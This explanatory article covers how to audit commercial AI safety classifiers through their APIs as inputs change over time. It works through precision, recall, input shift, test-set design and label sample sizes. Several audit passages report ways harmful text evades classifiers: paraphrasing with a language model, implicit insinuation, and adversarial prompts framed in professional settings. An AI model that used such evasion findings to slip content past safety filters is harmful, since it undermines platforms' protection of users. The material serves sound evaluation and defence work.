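# Auditing an AI safety classifier through its API when its inputs change

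## What is being audited, and what can an auditor see through an API?

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether a text, an image or a conversation breaks a safety policy. Social media platforms run such classifiers on users' posts, and chatbot companies run them on users' prompts and the language model's replies. Many of these companies use another provider's classifier through an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to query another). They send each input to the API and get back a label such as "harmful" or a score, usually between 0 and 1. The provider keeps the model's weights and training data.

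Auditing a classifier means checking how often it is right. A classifier that does well when purchased may become less accurate later, because users switch languages, invent slang and find new things to ask for, and because the provider can replace the model behind the API without any change to the customer's code. A customer, researcher or regulator who wants to know whether the classifier still works can use only the API's answers to queries and whatever correct labels they can get people to supply.

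### Where the classifier sits and what comes back

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, examined four closed commercial classifiers: OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective API, the moderation feature of Google Cloud Natural Language, and Clarifai. They describe two main uses. Platforms use the classifiers to moderate posts, and AI companies use them to screen the examples customers want to use to fine-tune (further train) a language model. A third use is screening live conversations with chatbots. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, study guard models, which are language models trained to classify instead of chat. A guard model can judge the user's prompt alone or the chatbot's reply given the prompt. These are separate tasks, so a low error rate on prompts is not evidence of a low error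 rate on replies.

For each input, OpenAI's free moderation endpoint returns an overall true-or-false flag, along with a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. A developer can also request moderation in the same call that generates a chatbot's reply, and receive separate results for the prompt and the reply. OpenAI advises customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic decision to block.

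Seven of the 13 categories accept text only, including sexual content involving minors. If a customer sends an image with no text, the endpoint returns a score of 0 in all seven. That 0 means that the model did not check the image for those categories, but it looks the same as a confident "harmless" score. A chatbot's refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing it refuses to help with, so an auditor has to decide beforehand whether such a flag counts as an error.

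With OpenAI's Decisions API, by contrast, the customer writes the question. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the API's general release on 22 October 2026; the service runs on GPT-6 Luna and handles questions with bounded answers. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) describes three answer formats that a customer can choose from. A "predicate" gives the probability that a condition holds, a "choice" picks one option from a list, and a "score" places the input on a customer-defined scale. A deployer who asks "does this message threaten someone?" as a predicate has made a safety classifier, even though OpenAI sells the service for decisions in general. The wording of the question is then part of the classifier, so error rates measured before a change in wording may no longer hold after it.

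Guard models answer in words. Llama Guard, Meta's series of such models, writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", the category of harm. An auditor who receives only that text has a label and nothing else. Some services that host language models also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) it might have written next. If the log-probabilities $\ell$ of both label words come back, the auditor can turn them into a score by a calculation equivalent to the one that Liu and colleagues use:

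$$s = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{safe}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Say the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.72 and "unsafe" 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over words that are not labels. The score is 0.18/0.90, or 0.20. (Whether a score of 0.20 means a 20% chance of harm is a separate question, and Liu and colleagues left API tools out of their study because the scores of those tools do not simply translate into probabilities.)

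The kind of output the auditor gets matters in practice. Suppose a threatening message scored 0.95 in spring and scores 0.55 in autumn, and the service flags everything at or above 0.5. The label is "harmful" both times, so only an auditor with scores can see how close the message has come to going unflagged.

### Error rates, in one example

The cut-off of 0.5 in that example is a threshold, the score at or above which an input is flagged. Customers who use the provider's ready-made flag accept the provider's threshold, while those who use the scores have to pick one. An error rate always applies to a classifier at a particular threshold, because the threshold determines which inputs are flagged. Achara and Chhabra applied 0.5 to all four of their services, then repeated the analysis at 0.7, and found that the choice could make a service's treatment of different groups more or less fair.

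If a chatbot receives 100,000 requests in a week and 1% are harmful under the deployer's policy, the prevalence is 1%, with 1,000 harmful requests and 99,000 harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags. With a recall of 90%, it flags 900 of the harmful requests and misses 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. With a rate of 2%, it flags 1,980 harmless requests. The deployer's reviewers therefore receive 2,880 flagged requests, of which 900 are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, which here is 900/2,880, or about 31%.

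If prevalence then falls to 0.1% and the classifier stays the same, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests and flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Precision is 90/2,088, or about 4%. Reviewers now throw out about 22 false alarms for every real case, up from about two. They could easily conclude that the classifier has broken, even though its recall and false positive rate haven't changed.

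With prevalence $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

In odds form, the ratio of right flags to wrong ones equals the ratio of harmful to harmless inputs multiplied by $r/f$. In the example, $r/f$ is 45, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so most flags are still wrong.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that get the correct label, is nearly useless at these prevalences. At 1% prevalence, the classifier in the example labels 97.9% of requests correctly, while a classifier that never flags anything labels 99% correctly.

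Providers sometimes publish comparisons that let a reader calculate how much a classifier's precision has changed. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* (Kumari) reports OpenAI's internal finding that the new tool cuts the images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones as the company's existing system. Finding about as many true cases among 52% as many flagged images makes precision about 1.9 times as high (1/0.52), which agrees with OpenAI's other statement that a flagged image is about twice as likely to contain abuse. Neither figure gives the precision itself, which could have risen from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%.

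### Who can measure what

A deployer is a customer who sends its own traffic to the API. It holds the inputs, so it can have people label a random sample and estimate how much of its traffic is harmful, how many of the classifier's flags are correct, and how much harmful traffic the classifier misses. An external auditor is a researcher or official who sees only the answers to their own queries. This includes a regulator that cannot demand logs.

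An external auditor can estimate recall and the false positive rate on inputs of their own choosing. They cannot estimate precision on somebody else's platform, because it depends on the prevalence there, which they cannot observe. Even if they measured the 90% recall and 2% false positive rate in the running example exactly, they could not tell whether the platform's reviewers are working at 31% precision or at 4%.

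An auditor who chooses the inputs can test how a classifier handles two wordings of the same remark. A random sample of traffic rarely contains such pairs, so it is poorly suited to finding weaknesses that depend on wording. Achara and Chhabra had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI language model, paraphrase comments from Wikipedia and from political forums on Reddit, and sent both versions to each API. Of the Reddit comments that OpenAI's service had flagged in their original wording, it flagged only 35% after the paraphrase. Achara and Chhabra read 100 harmful Reddit comments after rewording and judged that 16 had become harmless, which accounts for some of the drop but far from all of it. The experiment doesn't measure how often real users phrase things in ways that get past the classifier.

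External auditors can hardly begin to test classifiers for some harms. Possession of CSAM is a crime in most countries, so outside researchers generally cannot assemble test images, and OpenAI gives only vetted organisations access to its image classifier. Outsiders therefore depend on what providers publish. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers in this field had published almost nothing before OpenAI's model card (a document on a model's data, performance and limits). The card gives recall by group. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged "Black", against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that platforms need such figures to decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in a human reviewer.

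OpenAI has given deployers less directly usable information about its general moderation model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for each category of text. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The values range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A deployer cannot work out the recall at its own threshold from these values. OpenAI ran the evaluations on datasets available in September 2024, so they cannot reflect anything users have started writing since then.

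### Three kinds of input shift, and model change

Input shift is any change over time in the inputs, or in how they relate to the correct labels, while the classifier stays the same. Statisticians distinguish three forms, and each affects the running example differently.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. Suppose the chatbot opens in Brazil and half of its requests now arrive in Portuguese, with harmful requests as common as before. A threat should still be labeled harmful in either language. But if the classifier's recall on Portuguese is only 60%, it catches 450 of the 500 harmful requests in English and 300 of the 500 in Portuguese, and overall recall drops to 75%. The 60% is hypothetical, but a gap of that size would not be unusual. OpenAI reported one about as wide between groups of images.

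Label shift means that prevalence changes while harmful inputs and harmless inputs each keep their own distribution. The deployer bans a ring of accounts that sent nine-tenths of the harmful requests, and the harmful requests that remain look just like the old ones. This is the fall from 1% to 0.1%. Recall and the false positive rate do not move, because each is an average within one class and nothing inside either class has changed. Precision collapses. (If the policy settles the correct label of every input beyond doubt, label shift is strictly speaking a special case of covariate shift. It keeps its own name because the stability of recall and the false positive rate is so useful to an auditor.)

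With concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. For example, the deployer might change its policy to count requests for betting tips, which it used to tolerate, as harmful. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 requests ask for betting tips, and the classifier still flags 10 of them. There are now 1,500 harmful requests and the classifier catches 910, a recall of 61%. Concept shift can also happen without a policy change, such as when a word becomes code for a drug.

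| | Harmful requests | Caught | Missed | Total flags | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 2,880 | 90% | 31% |
| Covariate shift (half in Portuguese) | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 2,730 | 75% | 27% |
| Label shift (prevalence 0.1%) | 100 | 90 | 10 | 2,088 | 90% | 4% |
| Concept shift (betting tips now harmful) | 1,500 | 910 | 590 | 2,880 | 61% | 32% |

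The false positive rate is 2% in every row. In the last row, every input, score and flag is the same as at the starting point, but the number of misses has risen almost sixfold. The deployer cannot detect this increase from inputs and scores alone.

The provider can also change the classifier behind the API, with or without notice. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint, and warns that policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration. A customer's exposure to these changes depends partly on the model name in its code. OpenAI accepts, among other names, "omni-moderation-latest", an alias that it can point at a newer model, and "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", a dated snapshot. OpenAI says snapshots let a customer lock in one version so that its behaviour stays consistent.

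Snapshots do not last forever, though. OpenAI now marks text-moderation-007, the version Achara and Chhabra audited, as deprecated. They had warned that a newer model might change their results, and suggested that others send the same paraphrased comments to the successor model and compare.

In live traffic, a change in the model can look identical to a change in its inputs. If the share of requests flagged drops from 2.9% to 2.1%, harmful requests may have become rarer, or the provider may have installed a less sensitive model. A deployer can tell these apart by keeping a fixed set of inputs and resending them, since a lasting change in the scores of identical inputs has to come from the provider's side. An external auditor can run the same test but can't detect a shift in a platform's inputs, because they never see those inputs.

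### Why failure is silent

A safety classifier gives no error message when its accuracy drops. It keeps returning well-formed answers at the usual speed, and the wrong ones look like the right ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) traces the problem to deployers' assumption, mostly unstated, that future inputs will resemble the ones they used to calibrate the classifier. In Leong's example, accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, and nothing signals the drop unless correct labels arrive, which typically doesn't happen in real time in production. A periodic offline check might find the problem days or weeks later.

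When the classifier passes a message as harmless, a person has to read the message with the policy in mind to find out whether it broke the policy. Deployers buy classifiers largely to avoid that reading. Some other prediction systems get their labels without human review. For example, a rain forecast can be checked against the next day's weather.

The labels that do turn up are also skewed toward flagged inputs. Reviewers look at these inputs, and users whose posts were blocked by mistake may appeal, so a deployer gradually learns about the classifier's false alarms. Few people look at unflagged inputs. In the running example, the classifier leaves 97,120 requests unflagged, of which 100 are misses, so a reviewer who picked unflagged requests at random would read about 970 for each miss. User reports help on a public platform, where other people see the harmful post, but someone who has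 just got a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon is unlikely to report it.

The deployer's own code can also cause missing scores. Some deployers score inputs for safety with a reasoning model, a language model that generates hidden intermediate text before it answers, and cap the number of tokens it may produce to save money. Leong found that the hidden reasoning can use up all the allowed tokens. The model then returns an empty answer, and code that expects a number fills in a default score. With a cap of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave no valid score on any of 100 attempts. These are older models and Leong used one particular scoring prompt, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other set-ups. In any set-up, the remedy is to record an empty answer as a failure and never as "harmless". The same applies to OpenAI's combined generation-and-moderation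 call, which can return an error in place of the scores for a prompt or a reply.

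## What can an external test set show about the classifier's accuracy?

An external test set is a collection of inputs that people outside the provider have labeled as harmful or harmless. An auditor sends each input to the API, compares the classifier's answers with the labels, and calculates recall on the harmful inputs and the false positive rate on the harmless ones. These figures apply to other inputs only if those inputs resemble the ones in the test set, and they measure accuracy only if the labels follow the classifier's policy.

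Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim can be no better than the test that supports it. It describes a safety evaluation as a check of whether the model did the right thing with a given input. The paper is about chatbots, but the same check works for classifiers. A classifier does the right thing when it assigns the label that the policy prescribes, so building a test set starts with the policy.

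### Matching the labels to the policy

Most auditors start from a public dataset, whose labels rarely match the provider's categories exactly. Hate speech, for example, attacks people for belonging to a group. Toxicity is broader and includes any comment rude enough to drive people out of a discussion, such as "You're an idiot," which isn't hate speech.

Suppose an auditor tests a hate speech classifier on 1,000 toxic comments, of which 200 are plain rudeness that the provider's policy allows. A classifier that applied the policy perfectly would flag the other 800, and the auditor would report a recall of 80%. A classifier that missed a fifth of all hate speech would also get 80% on a set with correct labels. The auditor can't distinguish the two cases from recall alone, but can by reading the missed comments, because in the first case every one is a rude remark that targets no group.

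To avoid this, the auditor lists the provider's categories beside the dataset's labels and marks each label as inside the policy, outside it, or partly inside. The auditor then has to relabel or remove the items whose labels are only partly inside. The auditor also has to decide which of the API's scores to use. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, collected all the category scores that each service returned, picked the categories that best fitted each dataset, and took the highest score among them. That rule is reasonable, but each extra category gives a harmless item another chance to cross the threshold, so an auditor can raise both recall and the false positive rate just by including more categories. Achara and Chhabra point out that Google's moderation feature returns 16 labels, some of which may have little to do with safety.

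A deployer with its own policy needs two labels per item, one under the provider's policy and one under its own. If the classifier's output matches the provider's label but not the deployer's, reporting it to the provider as an error won't fix the deployer's problem. The deployer needs a different category, threshold or product.

### Choosing the inputs

The provider of a closed classifier seldom discloses its training data, so any item that was public before the classifier's release might be in that data. The classifier can get such an item right because it memorised it, a problem called contamination. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic recommends new and varied test data for this reason.

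The safest test items are those written after the model's release, which are easy to identify for a dated snapshot. If the date in "omni-moderation-2024-09-26" is accurate, OpenAI can't have trained that model on a post from 2025. An auditor who queries the "latest" alias needs fresh items for every audit.

Auditors also keep some test items private so that providers can't train on them later. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), includes test sets at risk of contamination among the things evaluators may decide to withhold. But the provider receives every input the auditor sends, and whether it may train on them depends on its terms of service. A careful auditor therefore keeps some items unsent until a result needs confirming.

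The harmless half of the set matters as much as the harmful half. If it consists of recipes and holiday plans, nearly any classifier will have a false positive rate close to zero. A better set pairs each harmful item with a harmless one that resembles it. For example, a question about killing a neighbour's dog could be paired with "How do I kill a Python process?" A classifier that flags any text containing "kill" would have perfect recall on such pairs, but also a false positive rate of 100%. Kumari reports that Anthropic wants developers to measure needless refusals alongside harmful compliance. One of Anthropic's examples is a model that should withhold instructions for a cyberattack but still explain how to defend against one.

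Auditors can also build pairs of sentences that differ by a single word. Hartmann and colleagues swapped terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, making 25,738 pairs from sentence templates and another 9,190 from a public dataset. The auditor doesn't have to label these pairs as harmful or harmless, but does have to assume that the swap leaves the correct label unchanged, which is more plausible for short neutral sentences than for hateful ones. On average, sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher than their counterparts, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. At a threshold of 0.5, an increase of 0.24 is enough to flag a harmless sentence that would otherwise have scored 0.3.

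If the classifier is supposed to judge conversations and the API accepts them whole, the test set should include some, with labels that apply to the whole conversation. Kumari describes an example from Anthropic in which a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner, and each question looks innocent alone.

Usually about half the items in a test set are harmful, because a random sample of traffic would contain too few harmful items to estimate recall. Precision on such a set does not predict precision on live traffic. The chatbot classifier with 31% precision at 1% prevalence would have 98% precision on a balanced set.

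### When annotators disagree

People who read the same policy often label the same item differently. The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of items and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.6.

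Hartmann and colleagues got about that figure when two of them coded the reasons for a sample of the services' apparent errors. Kappa was 0.61 for false alarms and 0.59 for misses, even after they had discussed the codes and left out the items that either of them marked "unsure". A fair number of the apparent errors were also doubtful. Of the items labelled hateful that OpenAI's service had missed, they judged 12% not to be hateful and marked 18% "unsure" (a code that also covered cases where they couldn't tell why the service had gone wrong), which leaves about 70% as clear misses. For Perspective, 13% of the apparent false alarms turned out to be hate speech that the dataset had mislabelled.

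Label errors distort the measured error rate most when the classifier's true error rate is low. Suppose 1,000 items are labeled "harmless" but 20 of them are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate correctly flags 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags about 20 of the other 980. The auditor counts all 38 as false alarms and reports a false positive rate of 3.8%, nearly double the true rate, because 2% of the labels are wrong.

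Auditors sometimes drop items on which annotators disagree. Hartmann and colleagues, for example, kept only items on which at least three annotators agreed. This makes the labels more trustworthy but the test easier. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, could measure this effect because one of its datasets recorded how offensive annotators had found each comment. The filter's recall was 19% on comments that all the annotators called offensive, and it fell further when comments on which opinions varied were included. An auditor who records every vote can report separate results for clear and contested cases.

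Labelling the test set with a language model is cheaper but introduces its own errors. Kumari reports that, according to Anthropic, AI judges can rate a response safe because it contains a warning, even when harmful information follows, and can favour models from their own developer. An auditor who used an OpenAI model to label items for a test of OpenAI's classifier might therefore understate the classifier's errors. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that the company advises checking automated graders against human experts, publishing the statistical uncertainty, and recording the test's configuration so that others can repeat it.

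### What the audits of commercial services found

In the largest of these audits, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud Natural Language, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective. They used four English datasets. Civil Comments, which has long comments, and HateXplain, which has short ones, contain mostly explicit hate speech. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate speech, which demeans a group through stereotype or insinuation, without slurs. A language model generated part of ToxiGen.

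The table gives recall, then the false positive rate, in percent.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92 / 8 | 80 / 44 | 75 / 13 | 48 / 7 |
| Google | 98 / 58 | 96 / 77 | 78 / 50 | 65 / 39 |
| Microsoft | 72 / 20 | 90 / 61 | 58 / 32 | 36 / 16 |
| OpenAI | 74 / 17 | 91 / 41 | 47 / 9 | 67 / 6 |
| Perspective | 79 / 3 | 79 / 42 | 45 / 22 | 25 / 1 |

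(One of these numbers is probably wrong. Half of the ToxiGen items are hateful, so OpenAI's reported accuracy of 70% there, with a false positive rate of 5.6%, implies a recall of about 46% and not 67%.)

A service's recall varies with the test set. With the same model and threshold, Perspective caught 79% of the hateful items in Civil Comments but only 25% of those in ToxiGen. The same service would therefore perform quite differently on a platform where users insult each other openly than on one where they do it by insinuation. Google's high recall is less impressive because it also flagged more than half of the harmless comments in Civil Comments. Of 400 ToxiGen items about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

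The high false positive rates on HateXplain may be partly due to policy mismatch. Hartmann and colleagues used a method called SHAP, which masks words and queries the API again, to estimate how much each word contributed to a score. This took over a million of their queries. "Coward" and "loser" were among the words that contributed most to false positives on HateXplain. A service that polices harassment in general might flag such insults on purpose, even though they aren't hate speech. That doesn't explain why "gay", "jews" and "muslim" also contributed to false positives.

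The coded sample of errors shows what kinds of harmless text the services flagged. Counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate speech and often repeat its vocabulary, made up 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, made up 10% of OpenAI's false alarms and none of Google's. Plain statements of fact that mention a group made up 35% of Google's. These percentages are shares of the false alarms, so an auditor who wants to know what proportion of all counter-speech a service flags would also need to know how much counter-speech the datasets contain, or build a test set containing only counter-speech.

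Shukla and colleagues built an external test set for AutoMod, Twitch's moderation filter. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering sense when the intent is clear. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases, none of them slurs, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write sentences that used them in educational or empowering ways. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at its "Some Filtering" setting and 98.5% at the maximum. Twitch can hardly object that the researchers applied someone else's policy, since they compared the decisions with its own written rule, but it could object that sentences GPT-4o wrote around 20 phrases are little evidence of what its viewers type.

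For the rest of the audit, they set up streaming channels that only the research team could see. One automated account posted comments to the chat, a second recorded those that got through, and a third received Twitch's notices of blocked messages. They sent over 107,000 comments from four datasets with AutoMod at its strictest setting, and it caught 22% of the hateful ones. On the two datasets of implicit hate speech, it caught about 7%. They then replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 offensive comments that AutoMod had missed, and it blocked all of them.

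The 22% recall might be so low because Twitch tolerates more than the annotators did, but Shukla and colleagues have some evidence against this. They gave seven open language models Twitch's guidelines and asked them to judge comments from the same datasets. The models' recall ranged from 72% to 86%, compared with 24% for AutoMod. This suggests that the labels roughly match the guidelines, unless the models recognised comments they had seen in training, which is possible with datasets this well known.

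Tests through product accounts have practical problems that API tests don't. Twitch kept banning the accounts, and the team went through 30 of them. Some messages also reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's log, probably because an earlier filter had removed them. A product can differ in this way from the classifier inside it, so AutoMod's recall shouldn't be listed in a table beside an API's.

Achara and Chhabra compared how services treat different groups, whereas the other two audits mostly counted errors. They measured demographic parity, which is the difference between groups in the share of comments that a service flags. They used comments about gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation, as well as 1,147 political comments from Reddit. OpenAI's service had the largest gaps and Google's had almost none. These results seem to contradict Hartmann and colleagues, who found OpenAI's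 service the least biased of their five in the word-swap test and Google's the worst overall, but demographic parity does not measure accuracy. Achara and Chhabra's baseline, which labels comments at random, had almost perfect parity. A service that flags most comments will also flag every group at a similar rate. If comments about one group are hateful more often, even a perfect classifier will show a gap. Achara and Chhabra partly allow for this by also comparing comments with a similar tone towards the group.

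Achara and Chhabra also tested reworded comments. Paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 Turbo caused a large drop in consistency, while translating one sentence of a comment into German and back left most labels unchanged. Comparing labels before and after rewording measures the classifier's consistency, but it measures error only if someone has checked that the reworded comments are still harmful. In the Wikipedia set, they found that 19 of 200 were no longer harmful.

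### Do public benchmarks predict performance on new inputs?

All three audits relied largely on public datasets, and a classifier may do better on those than on new data. For example, Jigsaw reports that its classifier, Perspective, has an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on test data that it held back from training. (AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Hartmann and colleagues got 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw published, but 0.83 on ToxiGen, 0.74 on SBIC and 0.70 on HateXplain. The gap could come from test items leaking into the training data, or just from Jigsaw's two datasets sharing a style and a definition of toxicity.

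In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested open-weight guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that he had written for the study. He left out commercial APIs because their terms of service restrict this sort of testing. Accuracy fell most for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and least for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that every model did substantially worse on the new prompts and that benchmark scores may be misleading.

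Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, against 7% of the new ones. A guard model that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls when there are fewer of them. Young also gives each model's accuracy on harmless prompts, which is enough to work out its recall on each set if we assume this accuracy is the same on both.

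| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% | 34% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87% | 42% | 84% | 38% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51% | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56% | 50% | 50% | 49% |

(Young's list of sources contains 100 more harmless prompts than his totals do. The calculation uses the totals, and the recalls it gives agree with the overall figures that he reports for each model.)

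LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the change in the mix of prompts, since it was already missing most harmful ones. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real, and far too large to result from having only 145 new prompts.

Contamination would explain them. These two models did best on the public prompts, as they would if their developers had trained on those prompts or similar ones. But most of the public prompts state their harmful purpose outright, while Young's new ones place it in a plausible professional setting and use styles that he expected to succeed. Harder prompts would produce the same pattern even without contamination, since models with higher recall have more room to drop. Young says that his results can't prove contamination.

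Policy mismatch is possible here as well. Two annotators can agree that a request in a professional setting is harmful when the guard model's developer meant to allow it. Young reports a kappa of 0.89 for the new prompts, which shows that the annotators share a standard, but the developer may use a different one.

Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report the largest gap between test sets. They measured the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of protectai-v2, another developer's detector of attempts to manipulate a language model. It scored a perfect 1.000 on 50 items that a language model had written for them, which they acknowledge overlap with public material, and 0.000 on 200 items from JailbreakBench that they describe as unseen. They take this as evidence of memorisation.

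protectai-v2's F1 of 0.000 on JailbreakBench is less informative than it seems. The table presents it as the best F1 at any threshold, which can't be right. Half of the 200 items are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. The 0.000 must come from one fixed threshold at which the detector caught nothing. Its AUC on the same items was 0.600, so its scores ranked harmful items above harmless ones slightly more often than chance. More importantly, JailbreakBench's items are mainly plain requests, some harmful and some not, and a detector of manipulation has no reason to flag a harmful request that doesn't attempt any. On that reading, Neves and colleagues tested protectai-v2 on its intended task with the first set but on a different task with the second.

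Young counts JailbreakBench among his familiar public sources, while Neves and colleagues use it as their blind test. Both can be right, because whether an item is unseen depends on the model and its training date.

A smaller gap also appears when the task changes less. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), cited by Neves and colleagues, compared the usual random split of the data with a test on a dataset that the classifier had never trained on. The usual split inflated AUC by up to 8.4 points. That is a large difference when comparing products, but much smaller than a fall from perfect to zero.

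A high score on the public prompts is a weak guide to future traffic, whether the classifier was trained on those prompts or they were merely easy, so the cause may not matter much to a deployer. It does matter to a regulator who suspects the provider of training on the test. The most direct way for the regulator to get closer to an answer is to write new items to the same guidelines as the public set, have people who don't know which items are new rate how openly each item in both sets states its purpose, and compare recall only between new and public items with similar ratings.

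Another way is to run both sets through an older classifier released before the public set existed. It can't have been trained on either set, so the drop in its recall is an estimate of how much harder the new items are. If its recall falls from 70% to 55% while a newer classifier's falls from 91% to 60%, difficulty accounts for about 15 of the newer one's 31 points, and the other 16 need a different explanation. This calculation assumes that harder items lower both classifiers' recall by the same number of points, which is a rough assumption when they start from such different levels. The method also requires a provider that still offers the old model.

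## How many labels are needed when harmful content is rare?

A deployer can have people label a random sample of its own traffic instead of relying on somebody else's test set. The number of labels it needs depends on whether it wants to estimate precision or recall. In the running example, where 1% of 100,000 weekly requests are harmful, estimating precision to within a few percentage points takes a few hundred labels, and estimating recall equally well takes about 20,000.

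### Why recall costs more than precision

To estimate precision, the deployer draws flagged requests at random and has people label them. If a share $\hat p$ of the $n$ labelled requests is harmful, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. With 500 labels and a precision of 31%, the interval runs from about 27% to 35%. We can use the same labels to estimate the false positive rate. The interval implies that roughly 1,860 to 2,100 of the 2,880 flags are false alarms. Because almost all traffic is harmless, this gives a false positive rate between 1.9% and 2.1%.

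Recall is harder to estimate because it also depends on the harmful requests that the classifier missed, which are unknown. In a random sample of all traffic, only one request in 100 is harmful, so finding 200 harmful requests takes about 20,000 labels. If the measured recall is 90%, those 200 requests give an interval from 86% to 94%. If prevalence falls to 0.1%, the same interval takes 200,000 labels, or two weeks of traffic.

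The deployer has already estimated how many flags are correct, so it could label only unflagged requests. This saves few labels, because 97% of the traffic is unflagged. The 97,120 unflagged requests contain 100 misses, so a sample of 3,000 would include about three. The formula above fails at such small counts (its lower limit is negative), but an exact interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Scaled up to all unflagged traffic, this interval corresponds to between 20 and 284 misses, or a recall between 76% and 98%.

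Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many random labels it takes to estimate a rate to within 20% of its value. A rate of 10% takes 865 labels, a rate of 1% takes 9,508, and a rate of 0.1%, which is about the miss rate among unflagged requests in the example, takes 95,941. That is nearly every unflagged request in the week. (The calculation assumes a pool much larger than the sample. Allowing for the size of a single week's pool brings the number down to just under 50,000.)

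When recall is high, though, the deployer can tolerate a larger relative error in the number of misses. If recall is $r$, a relative error of $\varepsilon$ in that number changes the recall estimate by about $r(1-r)\varepsilon$. A 20% error therefore changes the estimate by less than two points at 90% recall, but by more than four at 33% recall.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues showed how accuracy can mislead regulators by building a keyword filter that had an accuracy of nearly 95% but a recall of 33%, meaning it missed two-thirds of the toxic comments. They argue that regulators should read "accuracy" as precision and recall, and that the main obstacle is the cost of estimating recall.

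### When the sample contains no misses

Suppose people label 3,000 unflagged requests and find every one harmless. The estimated miss rate is zero, and the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if 3,000 labels had proved that the classifier misses nothing. The deployer should instead ask how high the miss rate could be and still produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.1\%$$

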